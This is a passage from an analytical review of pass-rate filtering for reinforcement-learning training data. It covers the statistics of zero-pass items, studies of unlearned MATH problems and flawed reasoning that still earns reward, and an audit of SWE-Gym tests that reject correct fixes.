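Guru and OpenDataArena claim that the zero-pass rule removes faulty items. Mistral makes that claim only for its majority check, and Song and colleagues justify their rule only on the grounds of learnable difficulty. These claims rest mostly on plausibility. Cheng and colleagues mention an analysis in which anomalous items often had wrong answer keys, but they report no error rate for the items they discarded.

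Many developers use a similar rule without making any claim about noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Seed-Thinking 1.5, Phi-4 and Skywork OR-1 among the models that used difficulty filtering before training, and gives the missing gradient as the reason. *GLM-4.5* (2025) likewise matches difficulty to the model to avoid batches of all-zero or all-one rewards. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, drew on Guru's data and kept items with intermediate pass rates "to ensure informative gradient signals".

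The two experiments that compare filtered with unfiltered data don't settle the question either. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Guru's math items with and without difficulty filtering. Filtering raised scores on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7% and on AMC from 52.1% to 58.4%, but lowered them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 82.3% to 73.1%. The filter removed both easy and suspicious items, so the gain in math could come entirely from harder training data.

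Song and colleagues filtered out tasks that the teachers always solved or never solved. They report that this raised the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, from 54.2 to 57.8%. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the unfiltered version sampled only from successful attempts, so tasks that the teachers never solved were missing from both versions. The 3.6-point gain therefore measures the effect of removing tasks that the teachers always solved and provides no evidence about impossible ones.

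Test data provides better evidence of what a zero pass rate means. *DatBench* (2026), a project to clean up benchmarks for models that read images, collected the questions that every evaluated model got wrong. A judge model then removed those it found ambiguous, mislabeled or impossible to answer without a sharper image.

| Benchmark | Failed by every model | Removed by the judge | Share removed |
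|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-VQA (text on book covers) | 6,068 | 5,531 | 91% |
| ChartQAPro (charts) | 693 | 335 | 48% |
| MathVerse (math with diagrams) | 608 | 234 | 38% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 342 | 131 | 38% |

The judge can also err, and these questions concern images, so the shares may not carry over to text-only math or code. But the shares vary too much between datasets for a zero pass rate to be a reliable sign of a faulty item. A zero-pass rule would have removed almost nothing of value from OCR-VQA, while most of the questions it removed from MathVerse would have been sound by the judge's standard, and the model has the most left to learn from those questions.

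### What builders of training tasks want

Published recipes mostly describe math and code from public sources. Large AI developers also buy tasks from specialized companies, which rarely publish their methods. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed nine people at such companies and at AI developers for Epoch AI, a research organization, and got written answers from nine more. These 18 responses describe some current practice but can't show how common it is.

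Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One success in 128 is a pass rate of only 0.8%. Mistral used only 16 attempts, and the larger number matters for hard tasks. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will usually fail all 16 attempts, but it has only an 8% chance of failing all 128.

One founder of a company that builds training environments said the reason to avoid a pass rate of zero is that the task might be infeasible. The founder made an exception for tasks that a second annotator had solved blind, meaning without seeing the reference solution. A blind solve is stronger evidence than a rare model success because it shows that legitimate work can pass, provided the annotator worked honestly. It doesn't show that the tests accept every correct solution, because an annotator might happen to choose the wording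 that an overly strict test requires, as two rollouts did on the pandas item.

It also costs money, though perhaps little compared with the alternative. Interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training.

*ProgAgent* (2026), on training models to combine tools by writing programs, describes an automated version of the same idea. An independent agent writes and runs a solution to each task and checks whether the instructions, tools and verifier are consistent. The developers repair faulty tasks and audit them again before measuring pass rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro then attempts each task eight times at each of four sizes, and a task stays only if its pass rate is above 0 and below 0.8 at every size. This removed 35 of 250 tasks. The earlier audit makes it more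 likely that a task with a zero pass rate is hard rather than faulty, but the filter still discards it.

Some practitioners would rather keep tasks with a 0% pass rate. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, and discarding tasks once they reach about 70%. The interviewee's reason for including tasks at 0% was that they become learnable after some training. It is hard to know which of these tasks are feasible, and a blind solve would help. *P1-VL* (2026), on a model for physics olympiads, also treats zero-pass items as either hard or malformed and tries to recover the hard ones.

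### What permanent exclusion costs

Some problems that a model never solves before training become solvable during it. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tracks 147 problems that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed in all 64 attempts. During 1,200 steps of GRPO, the share that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and then levelled off. A filter applied at the start would therefore have excluded a substantial number of problems that the model could later have learned from. It would also have avoided the rollouts on the rest, which still gave no signal at the end.

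Most of the rest were probably sound as well. As a teacher gave the untrained model more guidance, the share of the 147 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.2% to 85.4%. This doesn't prove the problems were sound, because hints that lead toward the answer key could help the model match the key even when it is wrong.

A developer can avoid the loss by leaving never-solved items in the collection. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a version of dynamic sampling, which keeps such items available for later. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to describe images faithfully, goes further. It includes items with 0 successes out of 8 as its "hard" category and discards only those with 8 out of 8. Its rewards come from rubrics with several criteria, so failed attempts can still differ in reward. But this means that an item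 with a faulty reference answer would also affect the model, even if no attempt fully passed.

The choice of threshold may affect test scores less than one would expect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares two similar definitions of items too difficult to learn from. Filtering by one definition removed about 5.0% of the usable training signal, and filtering by the other removed 27.6%. Across five training runs with each filter, the resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The result shows that a large change in which items a filter removes need not cause an equally large change in the trained model. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of less than one point, so it doesn't show that the two filters are equally good.

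## Hard MATH problems: what zero successes in a few attempts can show

If a model solves a sound problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, a 44% chance of failing 16, and a 4% chance of failing 64. A filter that drops items with no successes in 16 attempts, as several developers' filters do, therefore loses nearly half of such problems.

Whether a zero points to a faulty item also depends on how common faulty items are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are impossible and the other 800 are sound problems with a 5% pass chance. After 16 attempts, all 200 impossible items have no pass, but neither do about 352 of the sound ones, so a never-solved item has a 36% chance of being impossible. After 64 attempts only 30 sound items remain without a pass, and the chance rises to 87%. In general, if a share f of the items is impossible and each attempt at a sound item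 passes with probability p, then

$$P(\text{impossible} \mid 0 \text{ of } n) = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-p)^n}$$

| Attempts | Chance that a sound item gets no pass | Chance that a never-solved item is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 27% |
| 16 | 44% | 36% |
| 64 | 4% | 87% |
| 128 | 0.1% | 99% |

The table assumes that attempts are independent, that impossible items never pass, that 20% of the items are impossible, and that all sound items are equally hard. The last assumption matters a lot. If half of the sound items have a pass chance of 0.5% instead of 5%, about 290 of those 400 harder items fail all 64 attempts, and a never-solved item is only 40% likely to be impossible. Some builders of training tasks ask for one success in 64 attempts, which is a much better test for moderately hard items than for very hard ones.

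The share of impossible items matters too. If 5% of items are impossible instead of 20%, and every sound item again has a 5% chance of being solved on each attempt, an item with zero successes in 64 attempts has a 58% chance of being impossible. Coding collections can be much worse. Zhang and colleagues judged that 74% of the never-solved tasks in SWE-Gym have tests that reject correct fixes.

### How many math problems get a zero

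Much of the evidence on math comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a base model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 MATH training problems, or 15%. If 2% of the 5,584 had wrong answer keys that the model never matched, they would account for 112 of the 823. Faulty items would make up most of the 823 only if the error rate exceeded 7%.

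The share of problems with no successes varies with the model. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters six attempts at each of 1,000 MATH problems. The models failed every attempt on 28.7 to 43.5% of them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the range was 5.1 to 8.3%. If all four models saw the same 1,000 MATH problems, then the strongest model matched the answer key on at least 148 of the 435 problems that the weakest never solved.

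One of the never-solved problems asks how many ways 5 blue plates, 2 red, 2 green and 1 orange can be arranged around a circular table so that the green plates aren't adjacent. The answer key's 588 is correct, because fixing the orange plate leaves 756 arrangements, and the green plates are adjacent in 168 of them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got the problem wrong in six random samples but solved it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

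Greedy decoding alone reached the answer in the key on at most 6% of the math problems that all six samples had missed. Zhou and colleagues then added five runs in which they replaced the model's activation vector at the last prompt token with an arbitrary one, such as zeros or random noise. At least one of the six runs, counting the greedy one, reached the keyed answer on 10.3 to 22.9% of these problems. Zhou and colleagues use the edits only as a diagnostic and don't claim that the unmodified model would reach these answers in ordinary use.

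They conclude that sampling has a blind spot, but the recovery rate alone doesn't show this, because six more ordinary samples would also solve some of the problems. If a problem has a 3% chance of passing on each attempt and fails the first six, it has a 17% chance of passing at least once in the next six. Whether or not sampling has a blind spot, a fair number of these zeros came from the choice of attempts and not from an unreachable answer key.

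### Problems that earn reward and stay unsolved

Keeping every item with at least one pass makes sense only if the model can learn from those items. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) tested this assumption on small models in their ICML paper, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH levels 1 to 4, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on levels 3 to 5, and Qwen2.5-3B on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 math problems. They used GRPO with dynamic sampling and, by default, eight responses per problem.

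They call a problem hard if the model's success rate on it before training is below 10%. They call a hard problem "unlearnable" if the model earned at least one reward on it during training but the final model still solves it in at most three of 32 attempts (less than 10%). The label describes the outcome of a training run, not the answer key, so "unlearned" is a safer word.

To reduce noise, Chen and colleagues trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearned only if all three runs agreed. A problem counts as never rewarded if at least one run gave it no reward. The table shows shares of each model's hard problems, and the last column is what remains after subtracting the other three.

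| Model | Learned | Unlearned despite reward | Never rewarded in some run | Rewarded, but runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

Dynamic sampling let the unlearned problems through whenever a rollout passed, and the model still didn't get much better at them.

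### Remedies that failed

Chen and colleagues tested whether some problems went unlearned because passes were too rare. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem and trained on eight of them, always one correct and seven wrong, reusing a correct rollout from an earlier step when a problem had none. This slowed learning on the learned problems but didn't help the unlearned ones. Training on the unlearned problems alone, with 64 rollouts each, didn't raise their average reward much either.

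They also fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 800 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. All 800 had final answers that matched the answer key; 200 were for unlearned problems, 200 for learned ones and 400 for easy ones. Pass rates rose on the learned and easy problems, but again not on the unlearned ones.

Loosening GRPO's clipping of large changes in token probability or removing the KL penalty made no difference. Either mechanism might have prevented learning by suppressing the signal from unusual solutions, but correct rollouts on unlearned problems were about as probable under the starting model as those on other problems, and training clipped them about as often.

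Finally, they changed the training problems. GPT-5 wrote five similar problems for each unlearned problem and broke each unlearned problem into subproblems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers. The model learned the subproblems faster than it had learned the problems in the original learned group, but this barely improved its performance on the problems they came from. Leaving the unlearned problems out until the model had mastered the rest didn't help either.

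Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents these problems poorly. Their main evidence is that the updates from correct rollouts on unlearned problems point in different directions from the updates on other problems, so progress on those other problems doesn't transfer. They mention in a footnote that reward on some unlearned problems does rise sharply if training continues long enough, but validation performance drops at the same time. That looks more like memorizing answers than learning to solve the problems, so a rising pass rate on a hard item doesn't always mean the model is learning to solve it.

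### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One of the published rollouts answers a problem about a boy who repays a debt by babysitting for 39 hours. He earns $1 for the first hour, $2 for the second and so on up to $6 for the sixth, then the cycle repeats. Six full cycles earn 6 × 21 = 126 dollars and the last three hours earn 6, so he borrowed $132. In the rollout, the model adds the pay for the first eight hours to get 22, adds 11 twice without justification to get 44, and multiplies by 3 to get 132, which the verifier accepts.

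Chen and colleagues sampled 100 problems from each group and had GPT-5-mini rate, from 0 to 5, the reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers. The babysitting solution got a 1. Even before training, ratings were substantially lower for unlearned problems than for learned ones. During training, ratings rose a lot for learned problems, but many stayed low for unlearned ones. The lay summary of *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* attributes the occasional correct answers to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number. The ratings support this for many of the rollouts, but they come from a single model and describe groups, so they don't show it for every unlearned problem.

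The babysitting problem is solvable and correctly labeled, unlike an item with a guessable wrong key. It still produces the same kind of bad update in GRPO, because if the other seven rollouts fail, the one with the arbitrary 11s gets an advantage of +2.65. Removing every faulty item from a collection would not prevent such updates.

Such passes are common in larger models too. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to check correct-answer rollouts on DAPO's math collection for invalid steps. It flagged such steps in 20 to 40% of those rollouts for three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The share was highest on problems the model rarely solved. During training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model, accuracy rose steadily but the share of flawed passes stayed near 30%. These figures may be somewhat high, since Ding and colleagues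 found that many judge models object to harmless details such as unsimplified fractions.

They argue that flawed passes are useful at first, because a model that can't yet solve a problem properly may get partway there through a solution with a gap in it. In a preliminary experiment, treating flawed passes as failures gave better final results on AIME 2024 but slower early gains. Their final method therefore gives a sound pass a reward of 1, a flawed pass 0 and a wrong answer −1.

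This penalty has no effect on the hardest items. If one rollout in a group gets 0 and the other seven get −1, GRPO still gives the flawed pass an advantage of +2.65, the same as if its reward had been 1. The penalty matters only when the group also contains a sound pass. With one sound pass, one flawed pass and six failures, the sound pass gets +2.33 and the flawed one +0.90. Without the penalty, each would get +1.73. Ding and colleagues intend this shift, since they want flawed passes to help until the model finds better solutions. But on an item with a wrong answer key, the model will never find a better solution that passes.

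Grading the reasoning more directly can reduce flawed passes. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares training with rewards for final answers to training with rewards based on a rubric for the whole solution. The rubric cut "miracle steps", in which the right answer appears without a valid derivation, from 175 to 50. Cases where the model ignored a condition for using an operation fell from 232 to 113.

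However, training on final answers doesn't always lead to bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a run on MATH level 5, the hardest level, in which accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Two measures of reasoning quality, both 0.23 before training, rose to 0.51 and 0.42. Large gains in accuracy seem to go along with better reasoning, which fits the improvement Chen and colleagues saw on the learned problems. Flawed passes are a bigger concern on problems where accuracy barely improves.

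### Whether wrong keys could explain it

Chen and colleagues report no audit of the original answer keys. This matters because an item with a wrong but guessable key would look much like an unlearned problem. Rollouts would occasionally match the key despite poor reasoning, and practice on similar problems with correct answers wouldn't help.

Some of their results are evidence against wrong answer keys being the main cause. The 7-billion-parameter model reached the keyed answer on at least 200 unlearned problems, which would be surprising if most of those keys were wrong, although related models can share mistakes. Also, in the four flawed solutions that Chen and colleagues print, the reasoning is wrong but the final answers are correct when worked out by hand.

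Every problem in the unlearned group earned some reward, so any problem with a wrong key that no rollout ever matched would be among the never-rewarded problems, which Chen and colleagues set aside. The study does not separate faulty problems in that set from sound ones that were too hard. A simple first check would have been to have GPT-5 solve the original problems as well as the new ones and compare its answers with the keys.

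### Measuring the same problems again

In September 2026, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues published a partial replication, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 MATH problems and found that performance on the unlearned problems does improve. Over 100 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.04 on these problems, compared with 0.11 on learned ones and 0.38 on easy ones. Their setup differed from the original, particularly in limiting training rollouts to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120, which affects hard problems the most.

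They then examined how the set of unlearned problems depends on the rule for combining training runs. They started from 292 problems that a reference model solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts. The original rule excludes a problem if it went unrewarded throughout at least one run, which leaves 74 problems when there are five runs. Excluding only the problems that went unrewarded in all five runs leaves 228.

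The difference is so large because a hard problem can easily earn no reward in one run by chance. If it earns some reward in 80% of runs, it has only a 33% chance of meeting the original rule over five runs, but it almost always meets the looser one. Adding more runs doesn't fix this, because the original rule also requires a problem to test as hard in every run. With enough runs, only problems with no chance of passing would meet that requirement, and the never-rewarded rule would then exclude them.

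The original rule removed 218 of the 292 problems because they were never rewarded. Chakma and colleagues found that the model solved 116 of these, 53%, at least once in 128 later attempts. Their counts also imply that only 64 of the 218 went unrewarded in all five runs. Those 116 problems are the most direct evidence here that a zero during training doesn't mean the model can't reach the keyed answer. They weren't necessarily sound, though, since the model may have solved some of them with reasoning like that in the babysitting solution. The 102 it never solved weren't necessarily faulty either, because a 0.5-billion-parameter model is weak at competition math.

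### How repeatable a zero is

Two rounds of attempts pick out different sets of hard problems even when the model hasn't changed. Chakma and colleagues measure agreement between the rounds by dividing the number of problems labeled hard in both by the number labeled hard in at least one.

| Attempts per problem in each round | Agreement between two rounds |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
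| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |

These values come from a statistical model of how pass chances vary across the 1,023 problems, and the last one is a projection beyond the 128 attempts used to fit the model. To test the model, Chakma and colleagues fixed its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data. It predicted agreement of 0.81 and 0.84, and the measured values were 0.85 and 0.87, both within the stated intervals.

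One pass in eight attempts puts a problem above the 10% threshold, so the hard problems are exactly those with no passes. Two sets of equal size with an agreement of 0.63 share 77% of their members. If a developer discarded every problem with no passes and then repeated the measurement with the same model, about 23% of the discarded problems would pass at least once.

Most of this instability comes from sampling rather than from differences between training runs. With 32 attempts, two evaluations of the same model had an agreement of 0.80, while evaluations of separately trained models had an agreement of 0.75. For the same total number of attempts, a filter labels problems more consistently with one large check than with several small checks that an item must fail every time to be dropped. Pooling 128 attempts into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, but splitting them into four blocks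 of 32 and requiring all four to label a problem hard gave 0.79.

The explanation based on badly represented problems also becomes weaker. The updates on easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to each other as those on unlearned problems, but a typical unlearned problem had only 8 correct rollouts in 200 attempts, against 65 for an easy one, which made its average update noisier. With 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearned problems had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, and those were probably the easier ones.

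Unlearned problems also contributed to fewer updates, averaging 2.1 per run versus 3.1 for learned ones. This can't be the whole explanation either, because 22% of unlearned problems contributed to at least as many updates as the average learned problem and still improved slowly. The remaining possibility is that their accepted rollouts contain little worth learning. Chakma and colleagues couldn't test this because they hadn't stored the text of the training rollouts.

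They avoid claiming that unreliable labels ruin training, because their two filters removed very different amounts of usable signal and still produced models with similar accuracy. The test was too weak, however, to show that the filters are equally good.

### Losing hard problems and keeping lucky ones

For small models on competition math, zero successes in 8 or 16 attempts is weak evidence that a problem is faulty. A filter that removes problems on this basis before training will discard some that the model would have learned. For example, a sound problem with an initial pass chance of 3% has a 61% chance of zero successes in 16 attempts, and 3% is well within the range where Chen and colleagues found problems that models learned. With 64 attempts, the chance of zero successes falls to 14%, which is a strong argument for making more attempts or for having a stronger model grade the problems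 again, as in *Magistral*.

More attempts also produce more lucky passes, as larger groups do in dynamic sampling, and Ding and colleagues found flawed passes most often where the pass rate is low. One pass in 64 therefore gives less assurance than clearing the threshold suggests. Reading the accepted solution, usually the only one at such a low pass rate, would reveal errors like the ones in the babysitting rollout.

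## The SWE-Gym audit: what a pass-rate filter removes and keeps

The studies of MATH problems didn't check whether the never-solved ones had correct answer keys. Zhang and colleagues made this check for code in a preprint dated November 2026. They audited the hidden tests of SWE-Gym, then trained the same model on original, filtered and audited items. Dropping the never-solved items removed many faulty ones, but those faulty items had almost no effect on training. The filter kept the faulty items that the model sometimes passed, and these supplied about a fifth of the groups the model learned from.

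### From pull request to training item

SWE-Gym's items come from pull requests, which are code changes that developers submit to a project on GitHub. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, extracted 64,689 of them from 358 popular Python repositories. Each pull request supplies a whole item: the issue it resolved, the code just before the change, the developers' change as the reference fix, and their tests as the verifier.

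Running those tests requires the right version of every library the code depends on. Pan and colleagues set up these dependencies for 11 repositories. This took about 200 hours of manual work and left 2,438 items, nearly a third of them from pandas. The average item has ten fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, and about 750 others that must keep passing.

The only check on the tests was that the reference fix passes more of them than the original code. This shows that one patch can earn the reward, but a different correct patch may still fail because the developers wrote the tests with their own fix at hand. Pan and colleagues excluded tests focused on error messages from SWE-Gym Lite, an easier subset of 230 items, but not from the full collection.

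### Auditing one assertion at a time

Of the 2,438 items, 2,265 were usable and not duplicates. After further checks on the environments and issue texts, 2,001 reached the main stage of the audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check inside a test, such as a comparison of an output with its expected value. Both models received the issue, the tests, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not any model's pass rate on the item, so a low pass rate couldn't bias them toward calling a test faulty.

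If either model suspected that an assertion would reject a correct fix, each model had to write a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the suspicious detail, then run the tests on it. An item got a false-negative verdict only if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 items, mostly ones where the two ratings disagreed or were uncertain, the models also reviewed each other's patches and debated. This cleared 171 of them.

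Running the code shows whether the tests reject a patch, but the audit still relies on a language model to judge whether the patch should have passed. One issue from MONAI, a medical imaging library, describes a function that mishandles zero-dimensional arrays and traces the bug to a call, which it demonstrates on a plain integer. The hidden test also runs the function on an integer, so a patch that fixes only arrays fails. The two models gave opposite answers on whether the issue covered the integer case.

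Of the 2,001 items, 1,091 (55%) got a false-negative verdict. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. About half of the verdicts involve behavior that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth of the verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair many of these items by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Each repaired item went through the audit again, and only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. They removed the rest and count only the removed items as flawed. Some repairs make an item easier than intended. For one item from DVC, a data versioning tool, the added sentence has to name the function that the test calls, which tells the agent where the fix belongs.

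The resulting collection, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 items. The name is a little generous, since people checked only a sample of the verdicts.

### How far people agreed with the verdicts

Two of the paper's authors independently labeled 105 cases without seeing the audit's verdicts or using AI. In 75 of the cases, they decided whether the issue or the repository determines what a single assertion checks. Both agreed with the audit on 33 of the 45 flagged assertions. Among the 30 unflagged assertions, one author found three that the issue leaves open and the other found one.

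Both authors agreed with all eight of the flags they checked on never-solved items, but with only 25 of 37 (68%) on sometimes-solved items. Eight is a small sample, and even if only 69% of the flags on never-solved items were right, all eight would be right about one time in twenty. The lower agreement on sometimes-solved items suggests that the audit overstates how many of those are flawed.

The other 30 cases were patches that pass the original tests. One of the two authors rejected 10 of the 15 patches labeled wrong in the audit, and the other rejected 12. Each also rejected one of the 15 labeled correct.

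Human annotators for PAIChecker, a separate project, had already marked SWE-Gym items whose tests or patches go beyond the issue. The audit gave a false-negative verdict to 82% of the items they marked and 37% of the others. Among sometimes-solved items, the figures were 46% and 25%. The audit and the annotators found similar numbers of faulty items in that group, but often different ones.

### What was behind the zeros

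Difficulty here means how often Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, solved an item in eight attempts before training. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 original items. The model had never solved 77 of them and had sometimes solved the other 435. The tests were flawed in 57 of the 77 never-solved items (74%) and 85 of the 435 sometimes-solved items (20%). The gap remains under several other ways of counting.

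| What counts as flawed | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Items that the audit removed for rejecting correct fixes | 74% | 20% |
| The same, but only if both models upheld the verdict | 68% | 13% |
| Removed items plus those later repaired | 83% | 28% |
| Removed items, among those with one fail-to-pass test | 62% | 12% |
| Removed items, among those with four or more | 83% | 32% |
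| Items that PAIChecker's annotators marked, in the larger pool | 61% | 21% |

The fourth and fifth rows show that the gap is about as large among items with a single fail-to-pass test, so the number of tests doesn't explain it. Test count could have linked difficulty to flaws by itself, because an item with many tests is harder to pass and has more chances of containing a bad one.

The repairs also support the audit's verdicts. After a repair, the 9B model passed an item in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average. The average didn't change on unrepaired items that Zhang and colleagues measured again. A repair can also reveal part of the solution, as with DVC, so removing unfair requirements doesn't account for the whole increase.

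A zero pass rate is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault here than on the MATH problems, mainly because SWE-Gym has so many faulty items to begin with. It is still not proof, because 13 of the 77 never-solved items had no false-negative verdict, even if repaired items count as flawed.

More attempts make a zero pass rate a slightly better sign that an item is flawed. In the pool of 1,413 items from which the sample came, 71% of the items that the model never solved were flawed. The model then made 16 more attempts at each of these, with a larger budget. Of the items it still hadn't solved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those it now solved at least once. So after 24 attempts, about a fifth of the items with no passes were still ones that the audit didn't count as flawed.

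These shares may be specific to SWE-Gym. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited three other collections of coding items with a similar method and judged the tests too restrictive in 8%, 18% and 23% of the items, respectively. The audit recorded only the first fault in each item, so the true shares are probably higher. The Qwen Team also found that never-solved items tend to be of lower quality, so that tendency is not unique to SWE-Gym.

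### Which flawed items the model learns from

Each training run on the original sample had 80 steps, with 16 items per step and eight rollouts per item. Three runs produced 3,840 groups of rollouts, of which 2,365 contributed a gradient.

The 57 flawed items that the model had never solved came up in about 430 groups, but only 21 of those groups produced a gradient. In the rest, every rollout failed. The average reward on these items stayed at 0.8% throughout training. One of the 21 groups was for the Moto item whose tests require a change to a second function.

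The 85 flawed items that the model sometimes solved came up in about 640 groups, 461 of which carried gradient. These items make up 17% of the items and 19.5% of all gradient-carrying groups, or 12% counting only verdicts that both models upheld.

Dropping the never-solved items would therefore remove 57 of the 142 flawed items (40%), but only 21 of the 482 gradient-carrying groups on flawed items (4%). Zhang and colleagues also trained on a filtered set, in which they replaced all 77 never-solved items with sometimes-solved ones from the same pool. Twelve of the replacements were flawed, so the filtered set has 97 flawed items. The share of groups with no pass fell from 20.7% to 8.3%, but flawed items still made up 19.9% of the gradient-carrying groups, almost the same share as before.

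The filter would look much better on the whole pool, where 54% of items were never solved, compared with 15% in the sample. At the pool's percentages, a filter would remove about 540 of 660 flawed items, or 82%. But nearly all of the removed items would have wasted compute without changing the model, so a developer who counted flawed items before and after filtering would overestimate how much the filter had protected the model.

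Dynamic sampling would not have helped either, because it keeps exactly the groups that produce a gradient, and about 20% of those groups in these runs came from flawed items.

The filter also discards items that the model can learn from. In the original sample, the 20 never-solved items that weren't flawed produced about 40 gradient-carrying groups from some 150 visits, a far higher rate than the 57 flawed ones. In a set built only from audited items, the average reward on the never-solved ones was 7.6% during training. The auditing models were not given pass rates, but their verdicts separated the never-solved items that later earned reward from those that almost never did.

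### Rewarding a particular sentence

The 85 items that pass the filter include the pandas item whose hidden test checks for an unstated warning text. According to that warning, passing literal JSON to the function read_json "is deprecated and will be removed in a future version," and users should wrap the JSON in a StringIO object.

Two of the three training runs recorded each test result. The item came up six times in those runs, for a total of 48 rollouts. Eight passed. Another 15 failed only the test that checks the warning, and 11 of those passed once Zhang and colleagues removed the wording comparison. By that standard, 19 of the 48 patches were acceptable, but the verifier rewarded only eight.

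In the rollouts that passed, the model may have recalled the text from a later version of pandas in its pretraining data, or imitated similar warnings in the code. Either way, training made the model more likely to write that exact sentence. A habit of recalling upstream text helps little on a repository the model has never seen.

To find out how common such penalties are, Zhang and colleagues disabled the flagged assertions and reran the tests on rollouts that had received no reward. They could do this completely for 20 of the 85 items. On those items, 30% of the failed rollouts now passed, so only flagged assertions had kept them from being rewarded. Of 49 gradient-carrying groups, 26 contained at least one such rollout. Passing the remaining tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct, as the results on false positives below show.

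### Four training sets

The main experiment compares four sets of 512 items, with three runs on each. Three of the sets have the same mix of difficulty, with 77 never-solved items and 435 sometimes-solved ones. These are the original sample, an audited set from SWE-Gym-Verified, and the same audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches. The fourth, the filtered set, is easier. Its average pass rate before training is 57%, compared with 48% for the original sample.

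Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on two benchmarks that share no repositories with SWE-Gym. The first, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems that human annotators checked for clear descriptions, correct tests and solvability, according to SWE-bench. The researchers used 100 of these problems to choose the best checkpoint of each run and 397 of the remaining 400 for the final score. The second, SWE-bench Pro, also includes other programming languages and gives the agent different tools.

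| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Runs trained on the audited set gained an average of 2.5 points more than runs trained on the original set. Averaged over both benchmarks, the three audited runs gained 5.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points, and the three original runs gained 2.3, 1.5 and 0.4. On each benchmark separately, some original runs beat some audited ones. If the sets were equally good, all three audited runs would beat all three original runs on the combined average by chance one time in twenty. This is decent evidence that auditing helps, but three runs per set are too few to estimate precisely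 how much.

The result for the filter is less certain. Two of its runs gained about 2.7 and 2.0 points, but the third lost 2.0, which pulled the filtered set's average gain below the original's 1.4. Without that run, the average would be 2.3. Noise could easily hide a benefit of a point or two, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering is useless. It does suggest that filtering is a poor substitute for auditing, since even the best filtered run gained slightly less than the worst audited one.

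The models' scores diverged late in training. On the 100 problems used for choosing checkpoints, the untrained model scored 46.8%. The model trained on the original items reached 52.5% at step 30, then fell to 48.0% by step 80. The model trained on the filtered set ended at 49.3%, and the one trained on the audited set ended at 53.0%. The final scores leave out most of this decline because they come from each run's best checkpoint. A developer who trained on the original items for all 80 steps would have lost most of the improvement made by step 30.

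Removing flawed items and having more sound hard ones explain these results equally well, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In both the original and filtered sets, about a fifth of the gradient came from items whose tests reject correct fixes. But the sets also differed in how much they drew on never-solved items, which supplied 6.9% of the gradient-carrying groups in the audited set, 2.6% in the original and none in the filtered one. Training on another set with audited items but no never-solved ones would have helped separate the effects. If the results matched those of the audited set, the flawed items would be the likely cause of the difference.

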